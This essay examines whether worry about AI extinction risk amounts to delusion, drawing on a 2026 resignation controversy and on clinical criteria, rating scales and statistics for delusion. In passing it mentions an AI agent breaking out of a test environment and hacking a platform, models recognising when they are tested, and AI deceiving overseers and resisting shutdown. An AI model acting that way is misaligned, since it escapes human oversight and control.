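# Telling Warranted Worry About Unprecedented AI Risks from Delusion and Crank Belief

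## The charge of delusion and the three questions inside it

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could cause harm on an unprecedented scale, up to human extinction. Others answer that anyone who believes this is deluded, paranoid or a crank. Psychiatrists have criteria for delusion, and there are rougher tests for spotting a crank and for weighing a claim on its evidence. Some of these tests apply to a person and others to a claim, and people who make the charge seldom specify which they mean. The dispute is years old, but in September 2026 it spread beyond specialists to the United States Senate.

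### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) "and gambling with our lives", and that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that his argument was narrower than the headlines. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, not fake. In that race, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

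Evan Hubinger replied the same evening. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern among employees rose with seniority. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three posts.

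Coxon sounded milder in his interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the next day, and called the word "doom" "kind of silly". He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the race would lead it to do later.

Better-known scientists then backed him. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", as Ball recounts with some dismay in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and safely. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026)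 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

The political reaction took about two days. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, found it broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from the same companies, led by Democrats, with fewer Republicans joining. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI about a July incident in which one of its AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and said he was working on a bill.

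Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders now added the argument that the people building the technology admitted the danger themselves. He also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Hinton among the speakers.

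Critics then responded. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). The same day the AI researcher Gary Marcus published a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), in which he complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Five days later, in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the technology blogger Nathan Hamiel called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and described him as breathing the fumes of an "AI psychosis factory".

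Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made the strongest version of this charge. He said of Amodei, "I think he's completely deluded", and later called him "crazy", in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He also attributed "paranoia" to staff at AI labs who belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and said that "apparently people are having mental issues".

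The size of a warning's audience doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the gap partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people hear it repeatedly. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

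### What "deluded" can mean

Someone who calls a believer deluded may be answering any of three questions:

- Is the claim true?
- Does the believer's evidence justify the belief?
- Is the believer ill, and is the belief a symptom of the illness?

It is easy to slide from one of the three questions to another because in a textbook delusion all the answers are bad, but some can be bad without the others. For example, if a man believes that the woman next door is stealing his parcels, the answers can change with the circumstances.

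| The man's situation | True? | Justified? | Ill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His door camera shows her taking them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parcels vanish only when she is home, but the thief is the courier | No | Yes | No |
| He has always disliked her, and he guesses right | Yes | No | No |
| He has always disliked her, and he guesses wrong | No | No | No |
| He is in treatment for psychosis, and his camera shows her taking them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
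| He is in treatment for psychosis, and the courier has framed her | No | Yes | Yes |
| He is certain because her curtains send him coded messages, and she happens to be a thief | Yes | No | Yes |
| He is certain because of the curtains, and she is innocent | No | No | Yes |

The man with the curtains is ill even when he is right, because her thefts have nothing to do with why he believes in them. People more often forget the case of the man in treatment who has camera footage. He is ill, but this belief is not a symptom of his illness, and his footage is as good as anyone else's. So finding that a person is unwell does not by itself establish anything about a particular belief they hold.

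LeCun's remarks cover all three questions without separating them. In an earlier post, reported by The Decoder, he called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". "Deluded" here is ordinary English for "wrong", and LeCun gives arguments for the charge. He attributes the recent incidents with AI agents to leaky test environments and bad design, and considers them preventable. "Mental issues" is a different sort of claim, about people's mental health. It may have some basis, since Forlini mentions a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off over fears that their work could cause serious harm. But distress can be the result of a belief as well as its cause, and a person who accepts a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying might well lose sleep, whether or not they have good grounds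 for the belief.

Coxon instead applied the same vocabulary to the labs. He told Axios that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" inside them about OpenAI and China, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

Marcus is more careful. He accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies think, and that at least some of them are sincere, but he denies that the claim is true. He also doubts that the believers' evidence is enough to support it, because technical skill with AI gives nobody special knowledge of how wars go or how societies hold up under attack. He can make these objections without diagnosing anyone. Other critics called the warnings marketing, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of delusion because people who do not believe their own sales pitch are not deluded by it.

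### Five working definitions

Psychiatry's diagnostic manual has its own, more exact wording for delusion. For everyday purposes these will do:

- A delusion is a belief that a person holds with fixed conviction against clear contrary evidence, and that clinicians treat as a symptom. The man who reads messages in the curtains has one.
- An overvalued idea is a preoccupying belief that grows understandably out of a person's life and values and is not a delusion. A woman whose father died through a hospital's mistake, and who now gives every weekend to campaigning against that hospital, may have an overvalued idea.
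- A delusion-like belief resembles a delusion in content or conviction but does not meet the clinical criteria. Someone might suspect for an afternoon that the strangers on a train are talking about her, and laugh at the idea by evening.
- A crank belief is a sweeping claim that someone holds against expert knowledge without engaging with correction. The usual example is the amateur who has overthrown relativity and does not answer letters about the mistake on page two. It is not a diagnosis, and most cranks are perfectly well.
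- Warranted worry is concern in proportion to the evidence a person has, whether or not the feared event happens. People who run uphill when the tsunami siren sounds have warranted worry even if no wave comes.

None of the five depends on whether the belief is true. A crank can be right by luck, and Hubinger's worry could be warranted even if humanity is still thriving in 2100.

Whether worry is warranted also depends on who is worrying. Axios thought it reckless to ignore insiders, since they see models that the public has not seen. If that is right, the same level of alarm might be proportionate in a researcher at Anthropic and excessive in someone who has read one viral post. Marcus replied that what insiders have seen tells them about machines but little about the rest of the world, which may limit how much alarm their extra evidence justifies. Much of the disagreement between sensible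 people seems to be about how much weight to give that evidence.

### What exactly could happen

"AI catastrophe" covers several different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all and sorts the fears roughly by who or what does the damage. People might use AI to design biological weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or cripple critical infrastructure. An AI system might itself deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Or AI might start improving AI faster than anyone can follow and become too capable for its makers to control. Hubinger's fear is of this third kind. In a follow-up post that The Daily Wire quoted while attacking him, he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improvement.

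How bad the result would be is a separate question. Humanity could lose control of its future and survive. Christiano warned that "most people could die" after a permanent loss of control, which would not be extinction. Hamiel, though scornful, accepts that being disempowered is quite different from being dead, and he gives disempowerment a probability above zero. Marcus takes the dangers of cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. According to Semafor, Cruz said that his bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A senator can therefore support it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

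Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, and most catastrophes would fall short of it, so the probability of catastrophe can never be lower than the probability of extinction and is usually a good deal higher. The figures people cite are therefore hard to compare. Hubinger's 10% is for human extinction within ten years. Amodei's 25%, which he gave to Axios in 2025, is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes with billions of survivors.

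### Could, one in ten, certain

A claim about any of these events also comes in different strengths, and each strength needs its own kind of support.

The claim "this could happen" needs the least support, only a path from here to the event with no step that anyone can show to be impossible. In a PBS interview carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar described the insiders' worst case in these terms, as "on the table" and not necessarily probable. Hamiel objects that such claims are too easy to make. He quotes a study by the research organisation RAND that could not show, in any of its scenarios, that AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction, and that could not rule it out either. He says nobody ever rules out destruction. He is right that bare possibility gives little reason to act, since people don't change their plans because an asteroid could strike tomorrow.

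The claim "this has a 10% chance" needs much more support. Anyone who makes it needs to explain why the figure is not 1% or 50%. Axios notes that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, which makes it a weaker statement than a 10% chance of rain from a forecaster with decades of records. It is still a strong claim by everyday standards, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

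A claim that AI will certainly cause human extinction needs an argument that rules out every plausible route to survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come close to claiming certainty in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though even that is conditional on somebody building it. A claim that there is no risk needs an equally strong argument. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and is not worried "at all" about extinction, because he thinks such incidents are preventable. But preventable accidents often happen anyway, so his argument supports a low estimate of the risk better than an estimate of zero.

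Confusing stronger claims with weaker ones produces a good deal of false disagreement. Marcus's title denies that AI is going to kill all humans by 2030. Hubinger could agree with that title, since he puts extinction at a little over 10% and so expects humanity to survive. Marcus also rejects the 10% estimate, but he needs further arguments to do so. Coxon wrote "could" in his posts, while Hamiel attributes to him a later statement that there is a strong chance of everyone dying in the immediate future. If he made both claims, the second needs additional defence.

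### Why nobody can go and look

The man who suspects his neighbour can put up a camera, ask the courier, or call the police, and within a week or so he will have a fact that settles the matter for everybody. A worry about extinction by AI can't be settled this way, because the event lies in the future, has never happened before, and would leave nobody to record that the warning was right.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives is less help in judging a forecast of extinction than one might expect. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count the wet days afterwards and check that there were about ten. We can't test forecasts of human extinction over repeated cases like this. Suppose Ana puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, Ben puts it at 0.1%, and humanity is still alive ten years later. Ana gave survival a probability of 0.9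 and Ben gave it 0.999, so the result favours Ben by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who began with no preference between their views should now favour Ben's by only about 53 to 47. Survival would, however, refute anyone who had been certain of extinction by that date.

The warnings can't be validated, at least for now, but people can examine parts of them today, so Axios seems to go too far in calling them "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon says that models know when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. Hubinger says that AI is speeding up its own development and that his company has no plan for aligning the AI that results. These are all claims about the present that someone with access could find to be false.

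This matters for the charge of delusion, which requires clear contrary evidence. A doctor can show the man a week of footage in which his neighbour never touches a parcel, and see how he responds. Nobody can show Hubinger what will happen by 2036. A critic can point out a gap in his argument and learn something from his response, but a gap mainly shows that the belief is badly supported, and plenty of healthy people hold badly supported beliefs.

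## The criteria clinicians use, one by one

The requirement of clear contrary evidence comes from psychiatrists' diagnostic manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose fifth edition (DSM-5) came out in 2013. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), now in its eleventh revision. DSM-5 defines delusion twice, and only one of the definitions requires the belief to be false.

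### What the manuals require

The DSM-5 glossary defines a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality". The person holds it firmly even though almost everyone else believes otherwise and there is "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". Beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith, do not count as delusions. A value judgement counts only if it is too extreme to be credible.

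The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this glossary entry with the manual's chapter on psychotic disorders, which describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting ...". A true belief can meet that description. The corresponding passage in the previous edition, DSM-IV, called delusions "erroneous beliefs", so the association removed falsity from the chapter but kept it in the glossary. Palo Alto University's *What is Delusional Disorder?*, which draws on the 2022 text revision (DSM-5-TR), also describes delusions as fixed beliefs.

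ICD has moved in the same direction. According to *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology*, ICD-10 used much the same wording as DSM-IV and began its definition with a false belief. CISMeF's *Delusion*, an entry in a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms, gives the ICD-11 definition as a belief that is "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others". Because of the "or", a belief that nobody can show to be untrue may still qualify if the person is alone in holding it. ICD-11 also allows that evidence may briefly shake the belief.

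Critics object to nearly every part of the DSM wording. The Open Encyclopedia lists four complaints: a delusion might happen to be true, it is often unclear what would count as incontrovertible proof against one, the exemption for shared beliefs has no theoretical basis, and delusions may not be beliefs. Philosophers who make the last complaint point out that delusions often don't guide action the way beliefs do. For example, a man may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife but never search for his real wife.

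*Are clinical delusions adaptive?* quotes a different definition, by Ryan McKay, Robyn Langdon and Max Coltheart. They consider a person deluded if he or she holds a belief with a firmness "utterly unwarranted by the evidence at hand" and functions worse in daily life because of it. This definition depends on whether the belief is justified, not whether it is true. But it also requires harm, and some people with delusions manage their daily lives well.

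### Nine criteria and their exceptions

The definitions and interviews that clinicians use together supply nine criteria. *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* notes that not all delusions show the features in the usual definitions to the same extent. Ordinary beliefs also show these features.

| Criterion | A delusion that lacks it | An ordinary belief that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | A man infers from the order of his wife's receipts that she is unfaithful, and she is | A shopper thinks the bakery shuts at six, but it shuts at five |
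| Conviction | A patient thinks it likely, but not certain, that the newsreader is talking about her | A father is certain that his daughter loves him |
| Resistance to contrary evidence | A patient gives up the idea that his food is poisoned after weeks of testing it with a therapist | A football fan has seen the replay six times and still thinks the referee was wrong |
| Poor grounds | A woman thinks her neighbours insult her at night because she hears them do it, but the voices are hallucinations | A gambler backs a horse because he likes its name |
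| Self-reference | A man believes that the whole world has ceased to exist | An employee thinks the whispering in the office is about her birthday |
| Preoccupation and distress | A patient is serenely sure that she is a duchess and seldom mentions it | A mother waiting for biopsy results thinks her son may have cancer |
| Loss of function | An accountant believes that a film star is in love with him and never misses a day's work | A saleswoman who thinks flying is too dangerous loses her job |
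| Sudden onset | A husband's delusional jealousy builds up over ten years | A traveller realises at the airport that the oven is on |
| Accompanying signs | A man with clear speech and no hallucinations believes that his employer is poisoning him | A man who hears voices believes that his rent is due on Friday |

### Falsity, and Jaspers's jealous husband

A clinician tests whether a belief is false by making enquiries, such as ringing a relative or checking a record. This works for beliefs about receipts or poisoned food, but not for many others. In *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre (2026) says this is why "fixed, false belief" is not always a useful definition in practice. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Delusions* advises clinicians to think carefully before calling a belief a delusion if nobody can know with reasonable certainty whether it is true.

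Karl Jaspers, the German psychiatrist and philosopher whose 1913 work still shapes the manuals, listed three outward marks of delusion (certainty, resistance to correction and impossible content). But he thought it "superficial and wrong" to define delusion as a false belief that nobody can correct. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* recounts his counterexample of jealousy, in which a husband can have a delusion that his wife is unfaithful while she is in fact having an affair. Similarly, the man who reads messages in the curtains may really have a thief next door.

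If Jaspers is right, a clinician who confirms the affair has not ruled out a delusion. But *When Delusion Becomes Reality* concludes that delusion is much harder to diagnose when the belief is true, because the clinician then needs clear evidence that the reasoning was pathological.

### Conviction and resistance to evidence

Clinicians usually test conviction by asking the patient about it. Eisen and colleagues (1998), in *The Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale*, provide questions such as "Are you certain your belief is accurate?" They also warn that the wording matters. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who fears infection should be asked "How certain are you that you *will* get AIDS?", not "might get AIDS". A person can be certain that something might happen while thinking it unlikely, and an interviewer who misses this difference will mistake that certainty for a conviction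 that it will happen.

DSM-5 uses conviction to separate delusions from overvalued ideas, since a person with an overvalued idea can admit that it may be untrue. But conviction does not distinguish delusions from beliefs in general. *Understanding delusions* argues that a patient probably holds a delusion as firmly as anyone holds intensely personal beliefs, so to the patient it is simply a belief. Eisen and colleagues also cite a 1969 finding by John Strauss that patients with schizophrenia held some delusions with less than complete conviction.

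A clinician can test whether a belief resists evidence by proposing another explanation and seeing how the patient responds. Eisen and colleagues also have clinicians ask how the patient explains other people's disagreement and whether the patient has ever tried to prove the belief wrong. Rejecting evidence shows resistance only if the evidence is strong, and strong evidence can be hard to find. If a man thinks that spies follow him and are too skilled to leave traces, the absence of traces can't refute him. Coltheart and colleagues, whom the Open Encyclopedia cites, accept that some delusions are unfalsifiable in practice. But Carolina Flores has argued that people with delusions have the capacity to respond to evidence about those delusions. If she is right, a patient who doesn't change their mind may have this capacity but not be using it.

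### Grounds, and whether an outsider can understand them

"What makes you believe this?" is probably the most informative question a clinician can ask. Some patients have no answer. According to *The linguistics of schizophrenia*, delusions can "pop up" without much reasoning, and patients typically cannot justify them.

In the Capgras delusion, a man believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. He may look at her and not feel what he has always felt, and an impostor would explain the change. Followers of the psychologist Brendan Maher hold that a strange experience like this is the only abnormality involved in forming the delusion. Their opponents look for a second one, such as a fault in how the person evaluates beliefs, because the experience does not explain why he keeps the belief despite overwhelming evidence that she is his wife. If Maher's followers are right, a deluded person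 may be reasoning about as well as anyone would with the same experiences, so poor reasoning is an unreliable sign of delusion.

Jaspers instead asked whether an observer could understand how the patient's experience arose. *Delusion progression process from the perspective of patients with psychoses* (Hayashi, Igarashi and Harima, 2021) describes his method. The observer first tries to recreate the experience as vividly as possible, without presuppositions, then imagines being in the patient's situation and looks for a path to that experience from other experiences and events. Suppose a clerk has been stealing from his firm and now thinks that every policeman is watching him. Most people can follow how guilt and fear led him to think so. Suppose instead that a man sees a traffic light turn green and knows at once that he must save France, though nothing in his life or mood connects the two.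 Jaspers called this kind of experience un-understandable and thought it characteristic of schizophrenia.

A belief can be understandable in this sense without being reasonable. The clerk's fear is understandable even if the police have never heard of him. Whether a belief seems understandable also depends on the observer, since a psychiatrist with little imagination, or little knowledge of the patient's world, will understand fewer beliefs. Clinicians also often disagree about whether a delusion is "bizarre", a related notion.

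### Self-reference

A clinician looks for self-reference by asking whether strangers' remarks, television programmes or objects in the street seem to carry a message for the patient. ICD-11 lists this separately as delusion of reference, the belief that the events, objects or people around one have an unusual personal significance, usually a negative one (Find-A-Code, *MB26.03 Delusion of reference*).

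Pierre treats self-reference as a key feature of delusions. It is present in the most common ones, in which patients believe that someone is spying on them or has chosen them for a task, but not in all. The ICD-11 category in CISMeF's *Nihilistic delusion* covers the belief that other people, or the whole world, have ceased to exist. Jaspers also described experiences of the world's destruction, which Hayashi and colleagues count as a form of delusional mood, a feeling that something ominous and undefined is about to happen. Eisen and colleagues have clinicians score ideas of reference but leave that score out of the total, because such ideas are not relevant to every disorder with delusional thinking.

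### Preoccupation, distress and loss of function

Clinicians measure preoccupation and distress by asking how often the belief comes to mind and how upsetting it is. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* uses the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales, in which the person first sums up the belief in a sentence, such as "my neighbor is monitoring me through cameras in my home". The person then answers six questions, each scored from 0 to 4, about preoccupation, distress, conviction and disruption to daily life.

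Researchers disagree about how closely distress is related to delusion. According to *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, clinical delusions differ from the odd beliefs of healthy people in the distress they cause, not in their number. Yet Eisen and colleagues removed distress from their scale because it was almost unrelated to the rest of the scale, with a correlation of 0.13 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Both findings may be right, because Eisen and colleagues only compared patients who were already in treatment with one another. Distress may affect who seeks treatment more than it affects how delusional a patient is.

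Loss of function raises the same problem. A clinician asks about work, sleep and relationships, and looks for things the person no longer does. Eisen and colleagues also dropped this item, because they thought it measured the severity of the illness rather than how delusional the belief was. The DSM-5 criteria for delusional disorder, which Carepatron's *Delusional Disorder DSM-5* reproduces, require that functioning be "not markedly impaired" apart from the effects of the delusion itself. The accountant with the film star could easily meet these criteria.

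### Onset and accompanying signs

To establish onset, a clinician asks when the idea first came and what was happening at the time. Jaspers thought that the core delusions of schizophrenia, which he called primary, arrive as if by revelation, and that patients then build other delusions on them by conscious thought. Hayashi and colleagues asked 108 patients in Tokyo with schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder about four such experiences: an ominous mood, a sudden intuition, an ordinary perception that takes on special meaning, and a memory that takes on special meaning. Of these patients, 93% named at least one as an origin of their delusions. The researchers interviewed no healthy people, so the study does not show how often ordinary convictions begin with a mood or a hunch.

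A delusion can also begin suddenly and then grow slowly. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* quotes a person who, while driving home, began to hear voices that sounded like a radio between stations. The voices grew clearer with time, and the person thought that colleagues were judging every move and could read minds. Earlier work that Eisen and colleagues cite found that delusions in schizophrenia form and fade gradually.

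The signs that accompany delusions are often easier to observe than the belief itself. Empendium's *Key elements of the DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for common psychotic disorders* lists four besides delusions: hallucinations, disorganised speech, disorganised or catatonic behaviour, and negative symptoms, such as a loss of emotion or motivation. A diagnosis of schizophrenia requires at least two of the five, including at least one of delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. A clinician can therefore treat disorganised speech as evidence of illness without deciding whether a patient's claims about spies are true.

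The absence of these signs is weaker evidence of health. According to CISMeF's *Delusional disorder*, the condition typically leaves emotion, speech and behaviour unaffected except where they relate directly to the delusion, so an articulate and composed person can have a delusion. The disorder is rare, affecting about 0.2% of people by an estimate that Palo Alto University quotes.

### Scoring a belief by degree

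Because every criterion has so many exceptions, many researchers now ask how delusional a belief is, and in what respects, instead of whether it is a delusion. Two of their instruments show what this approach can do.

The Peters Delusions Inventory is a questionnaire for the general population. Emmanuelle Peters, Stephen Joseph and Philippa Garety published it in 1999 with 40 items, which a later version cut to 21. They took their themes from a standard psychiatric interview and softened the wording with "as if", so that one item asks whether you ever feel as if things in magazines or on television were written especially for you. Anyone who answers yes then rates the idea from 1 to 5 for distress, preoccupation and conviction. According to *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, the number of yes answers is added to the ratings to give a total between 0 and 336. Someone who says yes to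 five items and gives every rating a 1 scores 5 + 15 = 20, while someone who says yes to only two but gives every rating a 5 scores 2 + 30 = 32. A few absorbing ideas can therefore score higher than a larger number of idle ones.

*Assessing delusional ideation* (Martins, Castilho and colleagues, 2016) summarises the original study, in which 20 inpatients with psychosis scored higher than 272 healthy people on every scale and rating. The two groups' ranges still overlapped considerably, so a high score can come from a patient or from a healthy person with some unusual ideas.

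The Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale is an interview that clinicians give to people who are already patients. It has seven items: conviction, what the patient thinks others make of the belief, how the patient explains others' disagreement, how fixed the belief is, attempts to disprove it, insight (whether the patient sees a psychiatric cause for it), and ideas of reference. Each is scored from 0 to 4, but ideas of reference don't count towards the total, so the maximum is 24. Eisen and colleagues set the threshold for delusion at 18, with a required score of 4 for conviction. They tested the scale on 20 people with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance, and compared the results with an expert's opinion. The scale identified all six patients whom the expert considered delusional, but also two of the 14 whom the expert did not.

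Eisen and colleagues tested no healthy people, so their study doesn't show how much healthy people's scores would overlap with patients' scores. Judging by the scale's items, the overlap could be large for reasonable beliefs. For example, a geography teacher would score close to the maximum for her belief that the Earth is round if she is certain of it, thinks people who disagree are mistaken, has never tried to disprove it and sees no psychiatric cause for it. The scale is useful for measuring how firmly a patient holds a belief that a clinician already has good reason to think is a symptom, but it cannot provide that reason.

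### The beads task

Psychologists have also tried to measure the reasoning behind delusions without asking about any delusion. In the beads task, a researcher shows a participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, the other with 15 red and 85 blue. The researcher hides both jars, says that every bead will come from the same one, and presents beads one at a time in an order fixed in advance. The participant stops when ready to name the jar. Researchers usually class anyone who stops after one or two beads as "jumping to conclusions".

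Stopping after two beads can be reasonable. The probability of drawing two red beads is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 from the mostly red jar and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 from the other. A participant who initially considered the jars equally likely should now give the mostly red jar a probability of 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 97%. People with the bias want less evidence than others do before deciding, but their answers are not necessarily wrong.

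In *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias*, Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015) pooled the research. Across 33 comparisons with 1,935 participants, people with psychosis asked for fewer beads than healthy people. The difference was moderate, at 0.53 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals ordinarily vary). Between 48% and 60% of people with psychosis stopped after one or two beads, but so did 29% of healthy people and 38% of people with other mental health problems.

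These figures rule out using the task to test individuals. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would be hastier than a randomly chosen healthy person about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If 1,000 people took the task and ten of them had psychosis, then even at the top rate of 60%, it would flag six of the ten, along with 287 of the 990 healthy people. Only about one in 50 of those who jumped to conclusions would have psychosis.

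It's unclear whether the bias has much to do with delusions. Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan, in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, compared more narrowly defined groups of patients and linked the bias to delusions specifically. Dudley and colleagues found a smaller difference here. Patients with current delusions asked for only 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them. Doherty, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation*, combined 42 studies with 7,604 participants. They found that people with current delusions were still somewhat hastier than the general population, but found no meaningful link between haste and delusional ideas within any group.

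Smaller studies point the same way. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) found that 35 healthy people with high scores on the Peters inventory were no hastier than 32 low scorers. On the easier version of the task, the low scorers jumped to conclusions more. Carelessness may explain some of the earlier results. In *Delusion-like beliefs and data quality*, Sulik, Ross and colleagues removed 82 inattentive participants from an online sample of 1,002, and many of the links between biases and delusion-like beliefs shrank or disappeared. Inattentive participants may well both stop the task early and tick odd answers on a questionnaire.

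### Pierre's three questions

Pierre's approach is closer to clinical practice. He sees delusion as a matter of degree and looks at conviction, preoccupation, emotional investment and action. Plenty of people say they believe in angels, but they seldom think about them and admit, when pressed, that they aren't sure. His interviewer raised the difficult case of a man who drove from North Carolina to a Washington pizzeria in 2016 and fired shots inside because he had read online that politicians were running a paedophile ring there. The man had conviction and emotional investment, and he acted on his belief, but as far as anyone knows he had no psychosis.

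Pierre therefore asks three more questions to tell a conspiracy theory from a delusion: what evidence there is for the belief, whether the belief is about the believer, and whether conspiracy theory and delusion overlap in this person.

The question about evidence is mainly about where the belief came from. People who believe a conspiracy theory can usually name the website or video they learned it from. Pierre once admitted a young man to hospital for methamphetamine use. The man's main symptom was a belief in government conspiracies, and he told Pierre to look at Infowars, the site run by the broadcaster Alex Jones. Pierre found the same claims there and concluded that the man was repeating what he had read and had no delusion. This conclusion did not depend on whether the claims were true. But the question works less well for people with first-hand evidence, such as an accountant who has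 found fraud in her own firm's books, because she can't point to a website any more than a person with a delusion can.

On the question of self-reference, the gunman thought children were in danger and felt that, as a Christian and a father, he had to save them, but he did not think anyone was after him. Patients with paranoid delusions, by contrast, tend to act to protect themselves. Pierre adds that other people rarely find self-referential ideas plausible, which is partly why conspiracy theories spread while the beliefs of someone with schizophrenia stay more isolated.

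Pierre asks about overlap because a person can have both a delusion and a belief in a conspiracy theory. Some people who hear voices explain them by "gangstalking", the theory that governments or other groups single out individuals to spy on and harass with microwaves or devices that transmit voices into the skull. As many as one person in 250 believes in it, and believers have their own support groups. Such a patient can cite many websites and may also be hallucinating. The clinician has to separate the general claim that governments spy on people, which many people believe and which is sometimes true, from the claim that they are spying on this patient. The clinician then has to examine the patient's own evidence for the second claim.

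## How often clinicians agree

Two clinicians can ask a patient all the right questions and still disagree about whether the patient has a delusion. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several people judge the same cases separately and then comparing the verdicts. Inter-rater reliability is how closely the verdicts match.

Clinicians agree fairly well on whether a patient has a delusion, but much less well on whether the delusion is "bizarre", which means roughly that its content is impossible or makes no sense. Judging an AI catastrophe claim to be absurd is much like judging a delusion to be bizarre.

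### Kappa

Counting matching verdicts makes agreement look better than it is, because two people who are guessing will often match. The usual remedy is kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two psychiatrists, A and B, read descriptions of the same 100 beliefs and label each one.

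| | B says "delusion" | B says "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says "delusion" | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says "not" | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The psychiatrists agree on 20 + 60 = 80 of the 100 beliefs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each says "delusion" 30% of the time. If they had labeled beliefs at random at that rate, both would have said "delusion" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the beliefs and "not" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement was a little over half of the way from chance to perfect.

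Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose the psychiatrists each say "delusion" 12 times and agree on only two of those. They still agree on 80 beliefs overall, but chance agreement is now 0.79 and kappa is 0.05. So it is risky to compare kappas from a ward where most patients have delusions with kappas from a group where few people do.

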